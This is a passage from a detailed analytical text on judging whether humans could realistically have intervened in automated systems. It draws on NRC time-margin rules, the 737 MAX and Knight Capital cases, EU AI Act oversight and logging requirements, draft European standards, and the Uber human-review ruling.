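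Finally, at least one established crew, chosen at random, must demonstrate the action in real time. To keep the plant from making this too easy, the NRC says managers should not pick the crew that trained most recently or lay out the tools beforehand. Staff should start from where they normally work, even if that is the far side of the site. If a valve's handwheel is usually stiff, nobody should loosen it for the demonstration. After that, regular training may be enough for simple actions, but crews should periodically repeat the demonstration for complex ones, such as those that require several people to act in a fixed order, until every crew has had a turn.

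### Why one timed demonstration is not enough

Even a fair demonstration shows only how long one crew took on one occasion, with no fire. The NRC asks for extra time to cover three ways a real emergency could differ from the demonstration.

A demonstration cannot reproduce every delay. Crews don't practice in toxic smoke, and while the reactor is running an operator may only be able to mime turning a valve. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a radio may fail, or firefighters' hoses may block the way. People also vary in strength, memory, response to stress, and how well they can work in a breathing mask. The crew that performed the demonstration may not be on duty when the fire comes, so the margin has to cover slower crews.

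The time available is also uncertain. A fire may smoulder for an hour or destroy a cabinet at once, and a detector may pick it up early or late. A plant can allow for this by calculating T3 pessimistically, for example by assuming that the fire immediately disables everything in the room, or by making a realistic estimate and then accounting for the ways a fire could leave less time.

The NRC lets a plant justify less extra time if its tests are more realistic. If the crew wears breathing masks and works in the expected noise during a test, for example, the extra time has fewer unknown delays to cover. This gives plants a reason to make their tests harder, which few audit methods do.

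In 2004 the NRC asked six experts, including inspectors, risk analysts, an engineering psychologist and a former senior reactor operator, how much extra time is enough. In one of their examples, a fire threatened to open valves that would let coolant escape, and an operator had to pull fuses to keep them shut. A demonstration had taken nine minutes from the first alarm, and twenty were available. The experts privately estimated how much time a real fire might add, and their answers ranged from one minute to thirty. After they explained their reasons to each other and estimated again, five of them said between nine and twelve minutes, which would roughly double the demonstrated time, and the sixth said eighteen.

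In another example, where the crew waited for the valves to open before acting, most of the experts wanted nearly three times the demonstrated four and a half minutes, although they made those estimates in a hurry. For a job that took 24 minutes, the experts added about half on average. They eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly so that a crew could correct a mistake.

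The factor of two is therefore an informed judgement. The NRC searched for data on how long such actions take and found none that it could use directly. The experts' estimates converged only after discussion, and the NRC cautions that a dominant member can sway a panel and that consensus hides minority views. Experience suggests that the experts were right to expect delays. In one extreme case, a complex job that staff estimated would take thirty minutes took nearly ninety in a fairly realistic demonstration. That case does not show how much longer such a job would take in a real fire than in a demonstration.

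### The dispute over a fixed margin

While drafting the binding rule, the NRC considered setting one fixed margin for all plants. The industry objected strongly, and the NRC relaxed the proposal so that each plant could justify its own. The 2006 draft of the guide kept that flexibility and described the experts' factor of two in an appendix.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, still predicted that reviewers would treat the factor of two as the rule because the draft offered no other number. A task that staff could realistically finish in thirty minutes might then count as taking an hour, which many plants would not have. The institute also pointed out that the panel consisted entirely of NRC staff and contractors. The NRC answered that the appendix was only an example and did not bind plants or reviewers, and it repeated in the final guide that analysts do not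 always need to show a factor of two.

Its objection about double counting was stronger. Fire analyses already assume severe damage, so an analyst who adds a generous margin for the operators may count the same caution twice. The NRC accepted this in part. A plant that has calculated the time available very cautiously may argue that its caution already covers some or all of the uncertainty, but the plant has to make that argument. The NRC did not accept that the uncertainties were a by-product of the analysis, because doors can stick and crews differ.

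An association of boiling-water reactor plants said that no analyst could list every locked door, stiff handwheel and flat battery. The NRC replied that this was difficult but not impossible, and that a plant could use one generous time allowance, such as the longest anyone might need to fetch a key, for most of its actions. It agreed to leave out rare temporary conditions.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of nuclear power, argued that smoke is too unpredictable for any margin to cover and that plants would use the guide to avoid repairing their fire protection. The NRC maintained that demonstrations and margins together could deal with such conditions. Yet the final guide advises against crediting an action if smoke could significantly affect visibility, which implies that a margin cannot cover some conditions.

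The result is flexible but hard to enforce. The Nuclear Energy Institute opposed a fixed number but complained that the guide lacked definitive criteria and would leave too much to individual inspectors. Both complaints were fair, and no standard could satisfy both. An assessor outside the nuclear industry could reasonably start from a factor of two and let the operator argue for less, using the slowest drills and the omitted delays as evidence.

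### Standard times and response-time curves

ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society, gives designers minimum response times to assume when they must decide whether a plant can depend on its operators before there is a crew to time. It covers the wait until the first indication, the diagnosis, and the manipulation of controls, for which it allows at least one minute per step. These times are deliberately longer than real operators were expected to need. The NRC adopted the general idea of an adequate interval from the 1994 edition but not its numbers, which it considered too broad, probably too cautious for most fire actions, and without a clear enough technical basis.

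Standard times can also be too short if the analyst chooses the assumptions. An industry white paper proposed using the method for control-room staff who have to take over when a shared fault disables digital safety systems. Operating a suction valve, a discharge valve and a pump would count as a single one-minute step if the controls were on one touch screen, or three such steps if they were on separate screens. The white paper also argued that two separate alarms would send operators straight to their emergency procedures, so diagnosis need take no longer than a manipulation.

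In its comments, the NRC (2008) rejected that last assumption as unrealistic, because such a fault would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the diagnosis. It wanted real-time simulations to confirm the estimates. It also asked whether the white paper's response within about thirty minutes was counted from the event or from the first indication of it. Like the reaction times that engineers assume for pilots and drivers, standard times describe a hypothetical person until somebody tests them on real people.

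Simulators make it possible to time many crews on the same fault. Analysts can then plot a response-time curve, which shows what share of crews have still not acted at each minute after the alarm. Response times usually have a long tail of slow crews, so analysts often fit a lognormal curve, a bell curve drawn on a scale of ratios. The share of crews who act too late is then:

1 − Φ(ln(A ÷ m) ÷ σ)

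Here A is the time available, m is the median time required, σ measures how much crews' times vary, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate. Because the result depends on σ, no single multiplier of the median suits every task. If A is twice the median, fewer than one crew in a hundred will be late, provided all but the slowest twentieth of crews finish within about 1.6 times the median. If crews vary more than that, more of them will be late. The curve describes only the conditions in the simulator, and its estimates for rare failures depend on its assumed shape, since few studies run enough crews to observe a failure as rare as one in a thousand.

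### Ten minutes at the benefits agency

Suppose that after the night of the duplicated wage file, the agency installs a check that compares the finished payment file with the previous week's. If too many people are missing, the check alerts the duty team at ten to six, ten minutes before the file goes to the bank. The alert names the likely cause, so the team can diagnose the problem faster than before, but the agency now also requires the duty manager to get a director's approval before stopping a payment run.

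In drills, a typical team takes two minutes to notice the alert, three to diagnose the fault, two to get authority and one to stop the release and confirm that it has stopped. The total is eight minutes, so the action is feasible. A slow team takes a minute longer over each of the first three steps, for a total of eleven, and by the time it presses the button, the file has been gone for a minute. The action is therefore not reliable, and the agency may tell claimants only that some of its teams can stop a faulty run if nothing delays them.

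A response-time curve would give a rough estimate of the risk. If the median is eight minutes and one team in twenty takes eleven or longer, about one team in eight would miss the ten-minute limit. This estimate is optimistic if the teams knew a drill was coming, or if the director was always awake and near a telephone.

The agency can change either interval, as the following figures (in minutes) show:

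| Arrangement | Time available | Typical team | Slow team | Twice the typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 10 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Manager may stop the run without approval | 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Alert comes ten minutes earlier | 20 | 8 | 11 | 16 |

Removing the approval step costs nothing and brings the slow team within the limit, but with only two minutes to spare, which a delay such as a manager restarting her laptop would use up. An earlier alert helps more, because it leaves even the slow team nine minutes to handle problems the drills did not include. The agency could also send the file later, if the bank allows it. The stop button worked in every drill, and none of these changes involves it.

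The time available also needs checking. If the software releases the file as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for six o'clock, a run that finishes early may leave seven minutes instead of ten, and the typical team would also fail. If the alert is sent by text message and sometimes arrives two minutes late, the team loses those two minutes too.

These calculations apply to the next faulty run. For a past run, the agency has to use the times of the team that was on duty.

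### Systems too fast for any human

If the time available is shorter than the fastest team would need, the claim that a human could have intervened fails, whatever the control. An assessor can settle such a case without testing the control, by comparing the time available with the fastest response on record. To judge whether humans could have intervened reliably, the assessor has to compare the time available with the response times of slow teams, because the question is whether nearly everyone could have intervened in time.

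The one-minute allowance in ANSI/ANS-58.8 is a cautious assumption for designers and can't be used to rule an action out, because someone with a hand already on the switch may need only seconds. The NRC recognises that, above one minute, its yes-or-no method may be unable to give an answer when an action is complicated and only tens of minutes or less are available. If the action fails its demonstration, the plant can try to shorten it, for instance by storing tools where operators will need them or dividing the work among more people. If that does not work, the plant should rely on barriers, detectors and automatic suppression instead of operators.

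Fast systems often repeat the same harm, so the claim that a human could have intervened can be false for the first victims and true for later ones. Suppose the agency replaces its weekly file with instant payments, and a fault starts sending fifty payments a minute to the wrong accounts. The first payment leaves within a second of the decision, so nobody could have stopped it. If an alert sounds immediately and a typical team needs eight minutes to stop the system, about 400 payments go to the wrong accounts, or 550 with a slow team. If the fault would otherwise have run for an hour, the typical team still prevents 2,600 of the 3,000 wrong payments. The agency could honestly claim that its staff would limit the damage, but not that they could have prevented the first 400 wrong payments.

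Designers can make a fast system slow enough for people to control. If the agency holds every unusually large payment for an hour, a person has an hour to check it. Similarly, a fire barrier that lasts an hour gives firefighters at a nuclear plant an hour to work. Designers can also let people act on an earlier sign, as plant operators do when they take preventive action as soon as they locate a fire. The agency could let the duty manager suspend payments whenever an incoming wage file looks wrong, before any money has moved.

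An automatic limit, such as a program that cuts off payments once the total exceeds a set amount, may be the only safeguard that is fast enough. People choose the limit beforehand and can decide afterwards whether to restart the system, but the program stops it during the event. If the limit works, the agency should say that the system would have stopped itself, and should support this with tests of the program, since drills with the duty team would not show whether the program works.

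## What design documents and runbooks can prove

An operator who has to show that a person could have intervened usually hands over documents first. Design documents describe what the supplier built or meant to build. Runbooks give staff step-by-step instructions for handling a given event.

The specification for the benefits agency's stop control is good evidence of intent, including what the supplier intended a halt to change. It also lists the controls that ought to exist, so an engineer inspecting the live software knows what to look for. The runbook assigns the authority to stop a run. If it lets the duty manager do so without asking anybody, the agency can't easily argue afterwards that she needed permission.

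Documents are strongest as evidence against the organisation that wrote them, because an operator has little reason to record a weakness that isn't there but can easily record a strength the system lacks. If, under the specification, the stop button halts the program but leaves the night's suspensions on record, the agency cannot claim that pressing it would have got everybody paid. If the runbook requires a director's approval and the night rota has no director on it, the documents alone show that the authority condition fails, without a drill.

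Design documents and runbooks cannot show that the control worked, that the staff knew about it, or that they had time to use it. A runbook's instruction to stop a faulty run within ten minutes is a target, and someone still has to time the staff to find out whether they can meet it.

### Weighing a runbook

An assessor can learn a good deal about a runbook from four questions.

The assessor must identify which version of the document was in force and available to staff on the date of the incident. This requires the approval date, the revision history and some record of who received it. That version must also match the software running at the time.

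A useful runbook names the warning sign, the person who responds and the steps they take. "In the event of abnormal processing, relevant staff shall take appropriate action" names none of these. A better runbook might tell the duty manager to respond to the missing-payments alert by opening the run screen, pressing the stop button, waiting for confirmation and ringing the bank to check that no file has arrived. An assessor can test each of those steps and see where one is missing.

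*Was the document written before the event?* Organisations often improve their instructions after an accident, when they know which fault to describe. If the agency issues a runbook for duplicated wage files on the Monday after the missed payments, it deserves credit, but the duty manager did not have that runbook on the night of the event.

The simplest way to test whether a runbook can be carried out as written is to have someone on the rota who did not write it follow it on a practice copy of the system, without adding anything from memory. This soon exposes problems such as missing passwords and renamed menus. If staff have always stopped runs by phoning the supplier, the record of past stops is evidence for the phone call rather than the runbook.

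A runbook that satisfies the first three questions but has never been followed is evidence only that a capability was designed. For example, BDO found X's crisis procedure adequate without a crisis to test it on.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a crew may be unable to carry out a written procedure for intervening. The plane's engines were larger than those of the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

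Pilots could stop or reverse that movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they then had to turn a wheel by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined what Boeing had expected pilots to do if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing's assumptions included these four:

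- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would act immediately to trim away any extra force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Assuming that pilots would respond promptly, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so the assumption about pilots affected how much protection the aircraft needed.

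Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, because it was interested in the response whatever the cause. The test therefore left out the other warnings that a false sensor reading sets off, including the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Unlike the test pilots, who had one clear sign to respond to, the crews in the accidents had several that pointed to different checklists.

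The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all of them, on other airliners as well as the MAX. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that the existing qualitative methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. Boeing's safety assessment could therefore follow the official guidance and still misjudge how pilots would respond.

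### Three flights and one procedure

The written remedy was the runaway stabilizer checklist. As the NTSB summarises it, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set both switches to cutout and then trim by hand. Crews on three flights had reason to use it.

The NTSB's account of the first two flights comes from the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then moved them back. The problem returned almost at once, so he moved them to cutout again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. On the same aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew used electric trim to counter more than twenty movements over six minutes but did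 not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

These flights are evidence both for and against the checklist. One crew showed that cutout and hand trimming could work, but only after some trial and error. The next crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and lost control. Boeing had expected pilots to treat *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but the movements they met lasted up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilots trimmed and then began again, so they matched the checklist less obviously.

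Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018 that described the repeating pattern and referred pilots to the existing checklist. The FAA issued an emergency directive a day later, which added that the switches should stay in cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines put both into its manuals.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The sequence below comes from the flight recorder data in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. A lower stabilizer figure means the nose is trimmed further down.

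| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor gives false readings; stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up electrically for two seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; captain then trims up for nine seconds | ends at 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew sets the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
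| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose down and the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Switches back to normal by this time | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | – |

The crew reached the central step of the procedure 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked, and the stabilizer did not move when MCAS sent another command five seconds later. But it had stopped at 2.3 units, far below the 4.6 at which MCAS had started, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the speed passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots.

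At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer replied that it wasn't, asked to try it manually, and nine seconds later reported that this did not work either. The recording doesn't show whether he was turning the wheel. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary on an aviation safety site, the investigators accepted that moving the stabilizer with the wheel would have taken too much force and time. More than a minute later the crew turned the trim motor back on, contrary to the FAA's directive. They trimmed up only briefly, and MCAS then activated for the last time.

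The bulletin does well on the first three questions for weighing a runbook, because it was in force, it described the sign and the switches, and Boeing wrote it four months before the flight. It does badly on the last question, because Boeing had not tried the response in a simulator with all the alerts that a failed sensor would produce. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had used the cutout switches and landed, but that did not show that a pilot could turn the wheel at 340 knots with the stabilizer badly out of position.

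Boeing published the bulletin eight days after the Lion Air crash, so an assessor could judge that crew only against the general checklist.

### Where the investigators disagree

Investigators from three countries agree that MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, but they disagree about whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered.

The Ethiopian report gives one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which it treats as unrecoverable. The contributing factors it lists include reliance on one sensor, lack of simulator training and Boeing's failure to answer safety questions from Ethiopian Airlines. It also states that the bulletin and the directive did not work as intended.

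The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because Boeing built the aircraft in the United States, published a response in December 2022. It argued that the pilots could still have saved the aircraft if they had handled the emergency properly and followed the procedures then in force. It said that inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust were also causes, and that the airline had failed to prepare its crews to follow the bulletin.

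France's accident investigators, the BEA, accept the Ethiopian findings on MCAS, but their *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* puts more weight on the minute or so before MCAS first acted. The crew left the autothrottle on and did not complete the stall or unreliable-airspeed procedures, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA thinks the first officer, who had about 300 flying hours, was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

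Both the Ethiopian and American investigators had a stake in the findings, since the crash involved Ethiopia's national airline and a plane built by the largest American aircraft maker. The flight data give each side some support. In the NTSB's favor, the captain's nine seconds of electric trim fully cancelled the second MCAS movement, so the crew had a working control in that first minute. If he had kept trimming until the control column was light and then cut out the motor, the pilots would not have needed the trim wheel to undo most of the movement.

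The procedures do not show that this crew could have been expected to see the need to trim electrically before cutout. The order of actions was critical, but the checklist, as the NTSB summarised it in 2019, does not include that step. The instruction was in the guidance issued after the Lion Air crash. The BEA reports that crews in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, though they probably knew what was coming and were in no danger.

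Investigators also disagree about what the pilots knew. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that Ethiopian investigators concluded the pilots were aware of the guidance. The BEA objects that the airline distributed it only through Logipad, which could not show whether crews had read and understood it. On the cockpit recording, the first officer twice suggests the cutout switches, so he knew the most memorable step. It is uncertain whether he knew the rest, and a record that the airline had issued the bulletin does not show that he did.

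### Knight Capital, where nobody had written the procedure

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

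A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on the old function. When 212 customer orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market even after the customer orders had been filled. It made about four million trades in 154 stocks.

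The SEC found gaps in the written procedures at nearly every point where a person might have prevented or shortened this:

- The group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for developing and installing code, although other groups at Knight did, and none that called for a second technician to check an installation.
- Knight had no written protocol for retesting old code left on live servers. In 2005 staff had moved the part that counted filled orders, and nobody tested the old function afterwards.
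- It had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.
- It had no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The lack of incident guidance made matters worse that morning. While SMARS kept trading, the technology team looked for the fault and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old function then started on those servers too.

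A written procedure can also lead somebody to notice a message they would otherwise miss. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The SEC calls the emails a potential opportunity to fix the fault, but they barely meet the conditions for a fair "could have" claim because no one had the job of reading them. A one-line instruction telling a named person to read them might have given Knight more than an hour to act.

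The missing runbook shows that Knight had not decided who should disconnect the SMARS router or on what sign, which leaves little basis for saying that its staff could reliably have stopped it sooner. It does not prove that nobody could have. Knight's staff did eventually stop SMARS, and a technician who happened to think of disconnecting it early might have saved most of the money. The SEC is similarly careful about prevention, writing that a second check of the installation "could have" caught the missed server.

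Knight's compliance staff had written a description of its controls, but it was incomplete and partly inaccurate. They also reviewed the controls periodically, but disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The SEC's rule required the chief executive to certify that Knight's controls and procedures complied with it, though even that certificate would have been evidence only about their design. In March 2012 he instead certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. The wording was a drafting mistake, and he believed he was certifying the right thing. The SEC still treated it as a violation because certifying that processes exist is not equivalent to certifying that controls are reasonably designed.

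### What the AI Act requires on paper

Article 11 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to produce documents of this kind. The technical documentation must demonstrate compliance with the Act's requirements for such systems, including the oversight requirements of Article 14. The provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, which helps an assessor who needs to know what existed before an incident. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, among them an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help the deployer interpret its output. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

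The assessment covers what the provider thinks overseers will need. It does not record what overseers at a particular deployer have done, and usually could not, because the provider writes the file before the deployer has assigned anyone.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes the paperwork more concretely in a non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and it lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could produce. The deployer would record how much autonomy the system has and the procedure for overseeing it at that level. The provider would supply manuals describing how the deployer can interrupt the system.

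All 32 items on the list are requirements documents, manuals or governance papers, and none is a record of someone intervening. The guide does recommend a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. But the matching item on the list is a manual for that mode, so an assessor should also ask for the test results.

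One of the guide's two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid to give each family, a case close to that of the invented benefits agency. AESIA recommends that an official validate every proposal, and generally prefers this for high-risk systems even when volumes are high. A document that adopts the recommendation shows who is supposed to decide, but not whether the official has six minutes or six seconds for each family. Caseload figures would be much better evidence of that.

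The version of the guide revised on 10 December 2025 is also starting to go out of date. AESIA planned to update it after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which the EU has since adopted. The guide also refers readers to a draft standard that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but human oversight now has its own draft.

### The draft European standard on oversight

That draft is prEN 18229-3, from the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. An annex relates its clauses to the AI Act.

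The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the German standards body DIN, lists several topics that bear directly on whether a person could have intervened. The risk management headings cover the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. The draft separates measures for reviewing outputs afterwards, measures triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output) and what the provider must include in the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

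The clause on reaction timeframe could matter most to an assessor, because Article 14 does not settle how quickly an overseer must be able to act. If the final standard requires providers to state how long an overseer has in each risk scenario, an assessor could compare that figure with drill times. The clause on infeasibility might be as useful, because a provider that has documented that no person can intervene in real time will struggle to argue after an accident that someone could have. The headings do not show how demanding either clause is, and the reaction-timeframe clause takes up less than a page.

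DIN published the German edition of prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026, and its public enquiry closed on 7 October. Until CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard, an operator that cites it is citing a draft. It might change little before then. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional, temporary procedure for speeding up AI standards, under which a draft that gets a positive result at enquiry skips the formal vote. If prEN 18229-3 goes through that procedure, the committee will address the enquiry comments only in the next version.

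## What logs and case records can prove

An assessor uses logs and case records to find out what happened on a particular night, since a runbook only describes what the duty manager should do when something goes wrong. Logs are the time-stamped entries that software writes as it runs. In case records, staff note what they decided and why.

Logs are most convincing as evidence of what people did. If the benefits agency's log shows a stop command from the duty manager's account at 02:14, somebody using that account gave the command, and the next entries should show whether the program halted. But disputes about whether a human could have intervened usually arise because nobody did, and a log with no stop commands does not show whether anyone had the chance to give one.

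### Records of the opportunity to intervene

To find out whether the duty manager had that chance, an assessor needs records of what she could have done at each moment. They should cover what her screen showed, which alerts reached her, whether the stop control was working, and who was on duty with what access. Many systems record little of this, because software typically writes an entry when something happens, and a working control that nobody presses produces no entry.

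A log entry that the reviewer opened a case does not show whether the doubled wage was on her screen or two clicks away. The system can record this by storing a copy of each page as displayed, or by storing the underlying data and the version of the page layout.

Each alert needs at least two log entries, one for when it was sent and another for when it was received or seen. The agency's server can record that it sent a text message at two o'clock, but only a delivery receipt shows that the message reached the manager's phone, and only her acknowledgement shows that she saw it. An operator that keeps only the first entry will tend to overstate the time available to intervene.

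To show that the stop control was working, the system can send a harmless test signal every few minutes along the path a real stop command would take, and log the reply. If the program replied at 01:55 and 02:05, the path was very probably working at 02:00. Each reply has to identify the run it came from. Otherwise, after the supplier moves the program to a new server, the old server may keep replying, and the log will show a working control even though a stop command would not reach the program.

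The rota shows who was scheduled to be on duty, and sign-ins show who actually was, provided that each manager has her own account. If six managers share one login, even a recorded stop command does not identify the person who gave it.

An organisation that fails to keep these records at the time cannot make them afterwards. An action usually leaves traces elsewhere, so if the log of a successful stop disappears, the bank still holds a payment file with the previous week's amounts. An unused opportunity to act leaves no such trace. By Monday the supplier may have patched the software, and the screen that the manager saw on Friday now draws on different data, so pressing the button then shows only that it works that day. If the agency kept the old version and the old wage file, engineers can sometimes use them to see what the screen would have displayed, but they cannot recreate the phone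 signal in her house at two in the morning.

Staff may reasonably object to this much recording, since a system that captures every screen can also track how long each person is away from their desk. But an assessor mostly needs to know what the system offered the overseer, and an operator can record that without filming anyone or counting keystrokes.

### What the draft standards would have providers log

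Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, turns that duty into detailed requirements and accompanies the draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3. CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 to its national members for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

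The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change that does not occur. The note is valuable for oversight because it gives a provider grounds to log missing acknowledgements as well as those that arrived, for example that an alert went out at two o'clock and nobody had acknowledged it by ten past. The examples of events include changes in alarm states, in security status and in the accuracy of the system's predictions.

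Under the draft, logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor operation. These purposes do not include showing what an overseer could have done. Under the draft's note on traceability, logs should be sufficient to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could do this and still have no record of whether the duty manager's alarm reached her. Systems for remote biometric identification have their own logging requirements, and only that part of the draft's headings on what to log has an entry for the people involved in review.

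A deployer who wants evidence about its own overseers will therefore probably have to ask for more than the minimum or collect that evidence separately. The rota and the phone receipts are kept outside the AI system anyway.

How long logs are kept also matters. The AI Act requires many of them to be kept for at least six months. Where a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the draft goes further and requires providers to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A claimant who loses a flat after a missed payment may not bring a case until a year later. By then, an agency that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could lawfully have deleted them all.

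The draft also relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems that was itself still a final draft when prEN 18229-1 cited it. Some or all of its content counts as part of the European requirements, so a provider needs both documents to comply. The European draft takes its definition of de-identification from ISO/IEC 24970: removing the link between identifying details and the person they belong to. An operator that de-identifies its own staff protects their privacy but loses the evidence of who was on duty. Replacing names with codes, and having someone outside the team hold the key, would protect privacy and keep the evidence.

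### Missing entries and altered ones

An assessor has to know whether a log is complete before relying on it. One check is to compare it with a count from another source. If the payment record shows 4,000 new suspensions and the log lists 3,940, 60 decisions left no entry, and nobody can tell from the log whether a person looked at them. Numbering the entries in sequence also helps, because a deleted entry leaves a gap.

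Clock errors are a subtler problem. Suppose the agency's alert server runs three minutes slow. An alert logged at 05:50 actually went out at 05:53, so the team had seven minutes before the file left, not ten. A typical team needs eight minutes, so it would have been too late, though the log would show two minutes to spare. Where the margin is small, the assessor should ask how the operator keeps its clocks in step and compare the times that two systems recorded for at least one event, such as the transfer of the payment file from the agency to the bank.

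Tampering is a worry because the operator usually controls the log and has the most to lose from what it shows. A common technical defence is a hash chain, in which the software computes a short fingerprint for each entry from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one. The operator could still hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, unless an outsider, such as the auditor, receives the latest fingerprint every day. Any change to earlier entries would then produce a mismatch with the fingerprints the outsider holds.

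Even a perfect chain of log entries proves only that nobody changed them after the software wrote them. It doesn't prove that they were true in the first place. A reviewer may tick a box marked "file examined" without examining the file, and much of the dispute over human review is about whether such ticks are accurate.

### Uber's review team

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which ended their income from the platform. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. So the drivers' case depended on whether a human had really taken part in the decisions.

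The fraud review process Uber described looked sound. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and members of an operational risk team then confirmed fraud or ruled it out. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal first. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the law firm De Clercq.

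In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that there had been meaningful human intervention. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), it did so because the drivers had not contested that account. Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the review in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had or how they had influenced the decisions. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding of "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention". The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. It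 also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

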